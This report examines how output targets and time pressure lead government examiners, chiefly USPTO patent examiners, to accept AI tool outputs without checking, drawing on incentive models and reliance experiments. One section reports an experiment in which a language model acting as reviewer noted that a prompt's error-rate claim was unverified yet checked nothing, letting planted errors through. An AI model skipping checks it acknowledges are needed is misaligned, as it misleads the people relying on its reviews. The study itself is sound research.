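# Production quotas, time pressure and examiners' deference to AI

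## Examiners, output targets and what it means to defer to an AI tool

Governments employ many officials to decide whether individual cases meet a legal or technical standard. Patent examiners judge whether an invention qualifies for a patent, drug reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a new medicine, benefit adjudicators judge whether a claimant meets the conditions, and inspectors judge whether a factory or shipment complies with the rules. All of them are examiners in the broad sense, and almost all work under time limits. Many have an output target, or production quota, which is a number of cases or credited work units to complete in a given period. Others must decide each case by a fixed date.

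Agencies now give examiners AI tools that search, summarise, draft or recommend. One worry is that examiners who are short of time will accept a tool's output without checking it. Another is that an agency working faster with AI will raise its targets until examiners have no time left to check. Both worries are plausible, but each depends on several claims that could be true or false independently.

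### One application, from filing to decision

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) is a useful example because auditors have described its examiners' work in unusual detail. It employed 8,944 patent examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024 and received about 527,000 new applications that year, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

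Suppose an inventor applies for a patent on a fishing lure, which GAO uses as an example of a simple technology. The application contains a specification, which describes the lure and how to make and use it, usually some drawings, and a set of claims, which define exactly what the inventor would own. Contractors classify the application by technology, and the office routes it to an examiner who should know the field, though examiners complain that it often goes to the wrong person. An examiner might get 16.6 hours for the whole case, while the same examiner would get 27.7 hours for an application on satellite communication.

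The examiner first reads the application to check that it is complete, work out what the invention is, and settle the scope of each claim, meaning what its words cover and what they leave out. Everything later depends on that reading. An AI tool can already summarise the application at this stage. In September 2026 the office's chief information officer, Deborah Stephens, said that one such tool had summarised more than 100,000 applications for examiners, according to FedScoop's *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says*. Five months earlier, ordinary examiners were still barred from using generative AI for official examination work, according to Mondaq's *USPTO Plans For AI Implementation*, a summary of a session the office held in April 2026.

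The examiner then searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents, published applications and technical literature that might show the lure is not new. GAO estimates that searching can take about half of the 20 hours that examiners have on average for an application. AI use is most advanced at this step. *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (Hanlon, 2025), a memorandum amending the office's examination manual, now requires examiners to run a feature called Similarity Search on every utility or plant application (utility patents cover machines, processes, materials and most other inventions). The feature uses the application's text and classification symbols to list similar patent documents from the United States and abroad. Examiners can steer it by marking particular words, sentences or symbols for emphasis. The office has also run a pilot of automated searches before examination begins.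 The pilot's tool ranks the documents it finds from most to least relevant, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

The examiner then picks the relevant references and compares them with the claims. She asks whether the lure is new, whether it would have been obvious to a skilled person given what came before, whether it is the kind of thing that can legally be patented, and whether the application describes it clearly enough. Under the office's manual, USPTO's *Patent Examination Process*, she should test each claim against all of these requirements in the first review, even if it has already failed one. An AI recommendation would enter at this point. The plans officials set out in April included tools to map claims onto prior art and to help analyze novelty and obviousness.

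Finally she writes an office action, the document that tells the applicant what she has decided and why. The applicant can amend the claims and reply, and she then reviews the case again with much less time. Officials in April described editable AI drafts with source links and confidence indicators, but in September Stephens still listed the drafting of office actions among future capabilities. Even so, in October the acting commissioner for patents, Barry Schindler, said that AI agents in examiners' hands could shorten the review process to one year, according to Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*. A final decision took nearly two and a half years that spring. Schindler's figure is a hope, since nobody has yet measured how the agents affect review time.

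### Where the time pressure comes from

Output targets put pressure on individual examiners. The patent office credits finished work in units called counts and compares each examiner's total with a personal goal. In 2025 it began to require examiners to reach 100 percent of that goal, up from 95, as JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025) notes. One examiner told GAO that "if you don't meet [output] you are gone from the job", while a poor mark for quality was survivable. Examiners who meet or exceed their output and timeliness goals can earn bonuses, but there is no similar reward for quality. GAO gathered examiners' comments in six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected participants. The comments are decent evidence of what examiners believe but much weaker evidence of how often the office dismisses anyone.

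A backlog, the stock of cases still waiting for a first decision, puts pressure on the agency. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026) gives the patent office's backlog as about 838,000 applications in January 2025 and about 756,000 in August 2026, against a goal of under 599,000. The office set no date for reaching that goal and faces no fixed penalty for missing it, but applicants wait longer, Congress sends auditors, and the director has to explain. Going by USPTO's *The examination process* (2023), an examiner's own appraisal covers production, docket management and the quality of office actions, not the backlog. The backlog affects examiners only through managers' responses to it. GAO found that managers required more applications from each examiner, cut training and expanded the use of AI search tools.

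Each patent application is subject to two kinds of review deadline. The first is set by the patent office, which scores examiners on "docket management" in their appraisals. An examiner who misses the office's deadlines loses marks and may also lose a bonus. Congress has also set timeliness benchmarks for the office by statute. A 2021 evaluation by the research contractor MITRE, published by Commerce OIG (the inspector general of the office's parent department), found that the office did not meet all of them. The law generally compensates applicants for such delay with a longer patent term, but it does not grant the patent by default.

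Targets and deadlines affect checking differently. A target applies to an examiner's total output, so an examiner can save two hours on an easy application, such as one for a lure, and spend them on a harder one, such as one for a satellite. A drug reviewer with one large application and one decision date can't take time from an easier case, though she may be able to ask for more colleagues to work on it. Evidence about one kind of pressure therefore may not apply to the other.

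### Deference, overreliance and checking

Independent checking means testing an AI output against evidence that the examiner has looked at outside the output itself. Comparing a summary with the specification counts, as does following a source link and reading the source. Checking only that a summary is coherent does not count, nor does trusting a high confidence score, since the score is part of the output.

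Deference is accepting an AI output without checking it independently, whether or not the output is right. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong. The two overlap, but an examiner who checks a wrong output badly and then accepts it has overrelied on the tool without deferring to it.

Automation bias is a person's tendency to let an automated cue replace their own search for information and their own judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes the two kinds of error that researchers usually attribute to it. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the person adopts something incorrect that the system suggested. Automation bias can occur even when the person has plenty of time. Deference does not require misplaced trust, since an examiner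 may have real doubts about a list of search results and still accept it because she has run out of time. Training might reduce automation bias, but it will not give her more time to check the results.

Suppose the summary tool accurately describes the lure from the earlier example as a jointed body with a flexible tail held on by a wire, and the examiner takes that as the invention and begins her search without reading the specification. She has deferred to the tool, but this does no harm because she still finds the right prior art and rejects the broadest claim, which the applicant then narrows.

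Now suppose that the lure's only claimed novelty is the curve of its lip, which the drawings show clearly and the text describes in a few general words. An older patent has a drawing of the same curve and says almost nothing about it. Similarity Search uses only the text of an application, according to OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO*, so the older patent may well not appear in the list. The examiner treats the list as a complete search, finds nothing close and allows the claim, an error of omission caused by overreliance on the tool. The inventor now has a patent on something that already existed, and other manufacturers must pay for it, design around it or go to court. In a request to suppliers in May 2026, the office itself described relying solely on text-based or traditional classification searches as "no longer sufficient", particularly for highly visual applications, according to FedScoop's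 *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners*.

The first case counts as deference even though the answer was right, because the examiner did the same thing both times. When she accepted the output, she had no way of knowing which case she was in, and the result depended entirely on the tool. If only the bad outcomes counted as deference, an examiner who never checked anything would look careful as long as the tool was accurate. Deference can still be reasonable. Where a tool is more reliable than a hurried person, accepting its output may produce fewer errors than a rushed check would. Whether it does depends on the tool's error rate on the cases in question, and someone has to check some of those cases to estimate that rate.

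An agency that looks only at the decision cannot tell whether the examiner checked the AI tool's output, because a correct rejection reads the same either way. For AI searches at the patent office, Hanlon's memorandum requires the file to show the query and, once the examiner includes that query in the printed search history, every document it retrieved. This record shows that the examiner ran the search, but not which documents she opened. Supervisors reviewed about 6 percent of office actions when GAO looked, and JD Supra reports that they must now review all of them, but a supervisor looking for errors will pass a correct action however the examiner arrived at it.

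Skipped checks may also leave very few errors to find. In 2024 a small unit of experienced patent examiners tried deciding applications before reading the applicant's list of references. GAO describes preliminary results in which about 93 percent of the examiners did not change their first office action after reading the list. The trial did not involve AI and the unit had only 36 members, so the figure is weak evidence. Still, it illustrates how an office could drop a check and see almost no difference in its output until a case arose in which the check mattered.

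Researchers get round this by recording what people think before they see the advice. Rosbach and colleagues count "negative consultations", in which someone first judges correctly alone and then switches to a wrong answer from the AI. For numerical estimates there is a standard measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

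A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If a pathologist first estimates that 40 percent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. An agency's file normally contains the advice and the final decision but not the initial estimate, so the weight cannot be calculated. The office could obtain an equivalent by having examiners record their view before the tool runs, but the memorandum that made Similarity Search compulsory does not require this.

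### Four links to test separately

The full causal claim, from output targets to the disappearance of checking, needs all of the following to hold:

1. Targets limit the time an examiner spends on each case.
2. Less time on a case means less checking.
3. Where an AI output is available, it takes the place of the missing check.
4. Agencies turn the time that AI saves into higher targets.

A higher output target may not reduce the time an examiner spends on each application, because examiners can work extra hours to meet it. In all six of GAO's focus groups, examiners spoke of working unpaid hours or during paid leave to meet their goals, though GAO did not measure how common this is.

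On the second link, examiners in most of the groups said that they often run out of time before completing a thorough search. This is direct testimony about checking, but it is self-reported by people with an interest in getting more time. Patent office officials respond that extra examination time brings diminishing returns. If they are right, losing the last hour does little harm. Examiners could also save time on something other than checking, such as polishing the written action.

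The third link distinguishes a specific problem with AI from a general decline in care. A hurried examiner might lean on the tool, or might ignore it because using it takes time. In the patent office's surveys from fiscal year 2023, examiners said that the AI tools available at the time prolonged examination and were not yet useful. Requiring examiners to use a tool does not ensure that they rely on it, since an examiner can run the search, file the printout and never look at the results. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on whether time pressure increases reliance on automated advice have given mixed results.

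The fourth link is a claim about managers, and timing alone can't establish it. The patent office demanded more work from examiners and expanded its AI search tools in the same period, but GAO presents both as responses to the backlog. A large enough backlog could have led to both even if the tools had saved no time. Evidence for this link would have to show that an agency raised a target because a tool had freed up time, and would not have raised it because of the backlog alone.

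## Theory of how output targets reduce checking and why targets rise

An office can thoroughly review only as many cases as its examiners have hours for. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this as a capacity condition:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of cases that need review in a period, L is the reviewer hours one case takes at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer hours available in that period. Suppose ten examiners each have 69 hours a fortnight for casework, or 690 hours in total (C). If a proper review takes 14 hours (L), they can finish about 49 cases. If 60 cases arrive (V), either 11 of them wait or each case gets 11.5 hours instead of 14.

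Without an output target, examiners can take 14 hours on each case and let the backlog grow, whereas a target of six cases per examiner keeps the backlog flat but makes reviews shorter. The office's statistics would have shown a growing backlog, but they mostly don't show shallower reviews. If a share q of AI outputs are wrong and review catches a share d of those, the office finds V × q × d errors and misses V × q × (1 − d). Shallower reviews lower d, so the office records fewer errors while missing more.

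AI can relax the condition by cutting the hours a case takes, but applicants can also use AI to file more applications. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. One month is weak evidence of a trend. But if total review work kept growing by 30 percent a year, doubling the office's capacity would delay overload by only 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the work by 95 percent would delay it by 11.4 years.

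Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it is of little use for judging any particular office. The American patent backlog fell between January 2025 and August 2026, possibly because capacity had caught up or because each case was getting less review.

### When a check is worth an examiner's time

The capacity condition implies that something has to give, but it might not be the checking of AI outputs. That depends on what checking costs the examiner and what she gets for it. Suppose for now that she cares only about her own position. She should check an AI output when

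q × d × r × P > w × c

where

- q is the probability that the output is wrong
- d is the chance that her check would find the error
- r is the chance that someone later detects an error she missed
- P is the penalty she then suffers, measured in hours of her time
- w is the value to her of one hour, given her target
- c is the number of hours the check takes.

The left side is the penalty she can expect to avoid by checking. It is small because checking helps her only if the tool is wrong, she notices the error, and someone would have caught her if she had missed it.

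In this invented example, the tool is wrong one time in ten, a check takes five hours and finds 80 percent of errors, and P is measured in hours, so w is 1. The chance of detection, r, is 0.06, roughly what an examiner would face if supervisors looked at 6 percent of her work and spotted every error in it. Then q × d × r is 0.0048, and she checks only if P exceeds about 1,040 hours, or half a year of full-time work. Doubling r to 0.12 halves the threshold to about 520 hours. It's hard to imagine an office imposing either penalty for one missed reference.

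Now suppose she bore the whole public harm from a missed error. The harm occurs whether or not anyone traces it to her, so r drops out, and the check is worthwhile once the harm exceeds 5 ÷ (0.10 × 0.8) = 62.5 hours. A lawsuit over a wrongly granted patent would take far more hours than that. So the check is worth doing in a wide range of cases where an examiner who thinks only of herself won't do it.

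The target affects the rule through w, which is what she loses by giving up an hour now, not her wage. If she is comfortably ahead of her target, w might be 0.1, and a penalty of 104 hours is enough to make her check. If she is one case short on the last day of the fortnight, w might be 3, and the penalty would have to be above 3,000 hours. The rule therefore predicts that the same examiner, with the same tool, will check less as the end of the period approaches. An agency with time-stamped records could test this.

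A more accurate tool also raises the threshold. If the tool is wrong one time in a hundred, the required penalty is about 10,400 hours. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove more generally that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. Better-designed schemes may slow the growth, but any scheme that rewards only observed accuracy eventually becomes unaffordable as the error rate approaches zero. The theorem does not cover schemes that plant known errors and pay people to catch them.

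The result extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation facing it may rationally delay adopting a good tool, accept occasional failures with no real oversight, or prefer a less reliable tool that keeps its staff alert. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, likewise finds that an organisation that wants human effort is more likely to cut its investment in the AI's reliability.

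The paradox is a bit less alarming than it sounds, because some of the lost checking was no longer worth doing. In the example, cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent also raises the public-harm threshold from 62.5 hours to 625. The examiner's threshold is about 17 times the public one in both cases, since the ratio is 1 divided by r. Better AI makes careful checking harder to induce, but the examiner's interest differs from the public's because a missed error is unlikely to be detected.

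Two other models reach similar conclusions without assuming any automation bias. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, compare accepting the AI's answer with working the case out alone. A rational person accepts when

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − (cost of effort ÷ stakes)

where the stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. If effort costs a tenth of the stakes, someone who would be right 90 percent of the time accepts advice that is right 80 percent of the time. She knows that the tool is worse than she is, so training her to distrust it would change nothing.

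*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate and how hard to verify. The worker and the institution gain and lose different amounts from success and failure, so delegation can benefit her and harm the institution. In the model she delegates either everything or nothing, and a tiny change in her ability to verify, or in the AI's quality, can make her switch. If real examiners behave at all like this, an agency could tighten its targets for several years without any visible effect and then lose most of its checking at once.

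All of these models leave out conscience. Suppose the examiner dislikes letting an error through as much as she would dislike losing h hours, whether or not anyone finds out. She now checks when q × d × (r × P + h) exceeds w × c. With the original numbers and no penalty, h needs to be only 62.5 hours. A fairly modest sense of professional duty can therefore have the same effect as a 1,040-hour penalty, because it doesn't depend on detection. Her decision still depends on w, though, so a harsh enough target can stop even a conscientious examiner from checking.

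### Rewarding the part of the job that can be counted

The checking rule applies to one output at a time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain what happens across a whole job when an employer can measure only part of it. In their best-known example, teachers paid by their pupils' scores in basic skills may work harder on those skills and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

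In the simplest version, an examiner spends t₁ hours finishing cases, which the agency counts, and t₂ hours checking, which it can't see. Her effort has a cost that depends only on her total hours. If the agency pays her a for each hour's worth of finished cases, she maximises

a × t₁ − cost(t₁ + t₂)

Moving an hour from checking to finishing cases raises her pay by *a* without making the work any harder for her. So if *a* is above zero, she does no checking. If *a* is zero and she gets a fixed wage, she doesn't mind how she divides the hours she is willing to work, so she may as well divide them as the agency asks.

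Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when the work is worthless without the unmeasured task. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and miserable. A homeowner can't easily measure care and attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would draw effort away from both. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better, and their contracts often include such a bonus.

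This doesn't show that agencies should abolish output targets. The proof applies only if an unchecked office action has no value, but it still has some if the tool is usually right. Agencies also have a backlog to clear. More generally, the harder checking is to measure, the weaker the rewards for output should be. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully as well. Checking is harder to monitor because a finished office action doesn't show whether the examiner did it.

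AI may make the multitask problem worse by letting examiners finish actions with less of the unmeasured work. Before these tools, an examiner couldn't write a plausible rejection without finding and reading some prior art, so a target for finished actions also forced her to do at least some of that work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding a measured task is more attractive when doing it makes the unmeasured one easier, and less attractive when the two compete for time. The two tasks compete more when a tool can produce a plausible action from documents nobody has opened. The same target could then do more damage than it did before the tool arrived, even if the agency never raises it.

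### The ratchet effect and hidden time savings

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, studied what happens when an organisation uses this year's performance to set next year's target, a practice he called almost universal in economic planning. In the classic setting, the Soviet factory, a manager who beat the plan was rewarded but then given a more demanding one, so he had to weigh the immediate reward against harder targets later.

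Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an examiner earns a bonus for each case above her target, and management permanently adds a quarter of any surplus to the target. One extra case this fortnight earns her one bonus, but it raises her target by a quarter of a case, which costs her a quarter of a bonus every fortnight afterwards. Her losses equal her gain after four more fortnights and exceed it from then on, so she has an incentive to keep her output down unless she plans to leave soon.

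An examiner who uses an AI tool learns how long it takes and how much work it saves, while her manager sees only finished cases. If the tool saves her five hours on a case and she finishes five hours sooner, management learns that the old standard was too generous. She can hide the saving by taking the usual time. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* notes that this problem also arises in capitalist firms, including when a firm installs new equipment and nobody yet knows the right work standard.

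Fear of the ratchet protects checking if she spends the hidden hours on it. But she might use them to cut back on unpaid work instead, which would be understandable given that examiners told GAO they worked unpaid hours to meet their goals. The ratchet also makes examiners' reports about AI harder to interpret. In the patent office's 2023 surveys, examiners said the AI tools available prolonged examination. The simplest explanation is that the tools did, but examiners who expected any time saving to raise their targets would have had reason to give the same answer.

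There is experimental evidence that people respond to the ratchet. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market, and almost none when there was. It isn't obvious which condition is closer to a patent examiner's, because examiners can leave for private practice but the federal government has only one patent office.

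The American patent office also differs from Weitzman's factory in how it sets targets. An examiner's hours per case depend on the technology and her grade, not on how many cases she finished last year. One examiner's pace therefore has little effect on future targets, whether her own or her colleagues'. Hiding the savings would work only if many examiners did it, through a shared norm about how much work is reasonable. The incentive to hide them would be much stronger in an agency that based each examiner's target on her own past output.

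### Targets based on gross and net savings

An agency can unintentionally remove the time for checking if it measures the hours an AI tool saves without subtracting the hours needed to check its output. The examiner with 69 hours a fortnight and 14 hours a case has a target of about 4.9 cases. If a new AI tool saves her five hours on each case but its output takes two hours to check, the net saving is three hours. These figures are also invented.

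| How the agency sets the target | Hours allowed per case | Cases per fortnight | Hours needed if she checks every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 14 | 4.9 | 69 |
| Net saving of 3 hours | 11 | 6.3 | 69 |
| Gross saving of 5 hours | 9 | 7.7 | 84 |

With a target of 6.3 cases, the agency gets over a quarter more output and the examiner still has time to check everything. A target of 7.7 leaves her no time to check. If she checks anyway, she needs about 15 extra hours each fortnight. Examiners who skip the checks will meet the target without difficulty, which will make the target look reasonable.

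The target can rise to the gross figure without anyone choosing it. Suppose half the examiners check and take 11 hours per case, while the others don't and take 9. The agency measures an average of 10 hours and sets the target at 6.9 cases a fortnight. An examiner who checks every case now needs 76 hours a fortnight to meet the target, so some of the checkers stop checking. The next measured average is lower, and the agency raises the target. If this continues, the target reaches 7.7, even though the agency used accurate data on how long cases take at every step.

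Even the net figure can be too optimistic, because some errors create more work later. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which errors that escape review generate rework, and finds that average time savings can systematically overstate what the organisation gains, especially when it is already close to capacity. If one in ten unchecked cases came back and took 20 hours to fix, the agency would spend an average of two hours a case on repairs, as long as the checks would have taken. If only 6 percent of those errors were detected, however, repairs would average about seven minutes a case. Most of the burden would then fall on competitors, applicants and courts, so better accounting inside the agency wouldn't capture it.

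### A model of checking, and a test on a language model

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an October preprint by an independent researcher, is about the gap between time on the clock and time actually saved. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

Lijo treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within t minutes is

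1 − e^(−t/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The first few minutes of checking therefore find more than the next few. A worker who counts all the later costs of a missed error should check only if the AI's error rate is above a threshold:

threshold = k ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one)

When the error rate is above the threshold, she should check for k × ln(error rate ÷ threshold) minutes. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average (k) and 10 to repair, and missing it is as bad as losing 600 minutes, so the threshold is about 0.85 percent. She should check for about 12 minutes if the tool is wrong 10 percent of the time, and for less than one minute if it is wrong 1 percent of the time.

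The theory implies that a better tool doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through until it is good enough to use unchecked. As the tool improves, the worker checks less, and the two effects cancel out, so about 0.85 percent of cases go out wrong either way. The exact cancellation depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo finds that it fails under others.

The worker in Lijo's model counts the full loss from a missed error, but the examiner in the earlier example expects to bear only a small part of it. If her share is 6 percent, her loss from a missed error is 36 minutes instead of 600, and her threshold for checking becomes 5 ÷ (36 − 10), or about 19 percent. She therefore doesn't check a tool at all if it is wrong one time in ten. This is the same gap between private and public thresholds as before, in a model where she can also choose how long to check.

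Trusting the tool too much has a similar effect. If she believes its error rate is a tenth of the true rate, and the true rate is high enough that she still checks a little, she finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner and lets through ten times as many errors. When the time later lost to those errors is included, each task takes 33.5 minutes longer overall. An agency that timed only her part of the work would rank her among its more productive users of AI.

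Lijo then tested two of the model's predictions, using a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer instead of a person. It checked short financial briefs that each contained nine figures, and it could look up the source of each figure. Some of the briefs had a planted error. The prompt set the time for each lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error.

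When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as that rate rose, but the increase was abrupt, whereas the model predicts a gradual one. In 96 percent of reviews, the reviewer looked up either none or all of the nine figures. At an error rate of 2 percent, it looked up none in three out of four reviews, and at 10 percent or higher it looked up all nine every time. This is closer to the sudden switch that Huang and colleagues derive than to Lijo's own formula.

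In the other test, 30 percent of drafts contained an error but the prompt gave the rate as 3 percent. The reviewing model looked up about seven fewer figures per brief than when the prompt gave the true rate, and errors got through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the misses came from not looking. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the 3 percent figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

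This is useful evidence about automated review, which agencies may well try, but weak evidence about examiners. The language model was given its costs in the prompt and mostly calculated from them. It had no career, conscience or fortnightly target. Lijo says the experiment has no direct bearing on people. An older experiment on people, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, had a similar result. Recruiters were given AI tools of different quality, and those with the better AI put in less effort and judged job applications less accurately. This supports the idea that people relax when a tool is good, but it doesn't show what a quota would add.

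### When deferring to the tool is the right decision

So far the argument has treated skipped checks as a loss. The strongest objection is that a hurried examiner may be less reliable than the tool. Her check can even do damage, since she may overturn an output that was right. If f is the chance that she does this to a correct output, checking reduces errors only when

q × d > (1 − q) × f

Suppose the tool gets 20 out of 200 cases wrong. A hurried examiner catches 8 of those errors but wrongly overturns 9 of the 180 correct outputs. Her checks have taken hours and left 21 errors instead of 20. This happens more easily with a more accurate tool, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to overturn.

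This argument is good, and the usual replies don't fully answer it. Naito replies that the absolute number of serious failures is what matters in fields such as patents, and that this number can rise if cases multiply faster than the error rate falls. That's true, but for any given number of cases, the more accurate decision-maker still makes fewer mistakes. Naito's point therefore supports limiting the number of cases but doesn't support having a tired person recheck them.

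A better reply is that the examiner rushes because of the target. Given enough time, she might catch 16 of the 20 errors and spoil only 2 correct outputs, leaving 6 errors instead of 21. If an agency cuts her hours and then finds that the tool is more accurate than she is, it has shown only that deferring is better than a rushed check, not that cutting her hours was a good idea. Examiners' choice to defer doesn't show that deferring is right either, because in the model of Holstein and colleagues they would defer even when their own judgement was better.

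Deference can still be the right policy, but only if the agency knows the tool's error rate on that kind of case. Lijo points out that an auditor who checks n outputs and finds no errors can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/n. In his experiment, the model that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 attempts, which put its error rate below 2.1 percent. Full checking would have become worthwhile at 4.5 percent, so on those numbers skipping the review was justified. However, the patent office would learn little about the tool's error rate on fishing lures from an audit of satellite applications, and a new version of the tool may need a new audit.

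The tool's errors must also not be concentrated in the cases where errors do the most harm. Suppose that in 1,000 cases hurried examiners would make 40 errors, each wasting 20 hours of the public's time, while the tool would make 20 errors, each wasting 1,000 hours. The tool would make half as many errors but do 25 times as much harm. Something like this could happen with a text-only search tool if it mostly misses inventions whose novelty is in the drawings. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate, so examiners may not identify the most harmful cases without help.

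Finally, the office has to keep measuring the tool's error rate. If every examiner defers, the office stops producing independent decisions to compare with the tool's, and its estimate goes out of date as applications change. It would need to keep setting aside some cases for full review and include hours for them in the target. In Lijo's worked example, showing that a tool is below the 0.85 percent threshold takes 352 audits in a row without an error. At 14 hours each, that is about 4,900 hours, or more than two years of full-time work by one examiner, for a single kind of case.

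## Experiments on time pressure and reliance on automated advice

The models in the previous section predict that an examiner with a tight target will check less, but they aren't evidence that people behave that way. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested part of the prediction by giving people a judgement to make, an automated aid and a short time limit. People usually make more mistakes when they have less time, but this doesn't show that they rely more on the aid, because hurried people can make more mistakes without an aid too. The useful experiments also measure how often, or how far, people move towards the aid's answer.

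### Matching faces in two, five or ten seconds

Border officers must decide whether a passport photograph shows the traveller in front of them, sometimes with a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave a simpler version of this job to 129 people recruited online. Each participant judged 78 pairs of faces, seeing a third of them for two seconds, a third for five and a third for ten. After each pair disappeared, the participant said whether the faces belonged to the same person, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and gave a final answer. The system was right 92.3 percent of the time, and the researchers told participants this.

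| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Gain | Trials on which people changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points | 14.8% |

The figures for accuracy before advice were calculated by subtraction from the published averages. Across all three time limits, advice raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent. With a two-second limit, the gain was significantly larger than with a ten-second limit, and people changed their answers more often.

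Hua and colleagues point out that hurried people started with more wrong answers, so they disagreed with an accurate aid more often and had more chances to change their minds. This explains some of the apparent growth in reliance. A rough calculation from the same averages suggests that people deferred to the aid in about half of their disagreements with it, whether they had seen the faces for two seconds or ten. Much of the rise may therefore reflect more frequent disagreement, with people only slightly more willing to defer.

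The aid was wrong on two pairs at each viewing time, for a total of 774 trials across the group. On 138 of them, about 18 percent, people switched from a correct answer to the aid's wrong one. When the aid was wrong, its advice cut accuracy by 44 percent at two seconds, 45 percent at five and 31 percent at ten. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if time pressure increases overreliance, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The aid made only two errors per person at each viewing time, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference.

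Participants' own doubts seem to have influenced them more than the quality of the advice. Those who had called their first answer a guess switched to agree with the aid on 30 percent of trials when it was right and 33 percent when it was wrong. Those who had been sure switched on 6.7 percent in both cases. The faces had gone before the advice appeared, so participants could check it only against memory, whereas a patent examiner can go back to the specification. The experiment is therefore better evidence about deference when checking is nearly impossible than about whether people skip a check they could have made.

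Most participants would have done better by deferring more. Anyone who copied every answer would have scored 92.3 percent, well above the average for aided participants at any time limit, so deference can be rational in this task.

Hua and colleagues also report an earlier preregistered experiment, whose hypotheses and methods they had fixed publicly beforehand. It used different faces and a large sample. The results were in the predicted direction but weren't significant. The researchers think participants did so well on their own that the aid had little to add, so they chose harder faces for the second experiment. That explanation is reasonable, but the effect appeared in only one of the two experiments, on a task where unaided people were wrong about a third of the time.

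### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Most of these experiments use members of the public, but Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI estimates came from a working cell detector. About half were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

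The AI reduced the experts' average error. Working alone, they were off by 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2, so hurried experts who used the AI did slightly better than unhurried experts who worked alone.

To count errors that the AI had caused, the researchers used a clinical threshold of 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7 percent, an expert who was initially on the correct side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the expert followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one. Harmful reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. The rate among wrong AI estimates must be higher than 7 percent, because the 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right and could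 not have caused a harmful reversal.

Time pressure did affect how far people moved towards the AI's estimate. The measure is a variant of the weight of advice:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20 percent tumour cells and the AI estimates 50 percent. Her final estimate would be 34.4 percent at a reliance of 0.48 and 36.2 percent at 0.54, so the countdown raises it by less than two percentage points. If two estimates are independent and equally accurate, a weight of about 0.5 is sensible, so neither reliance figure on its own is a sign of blind trust.

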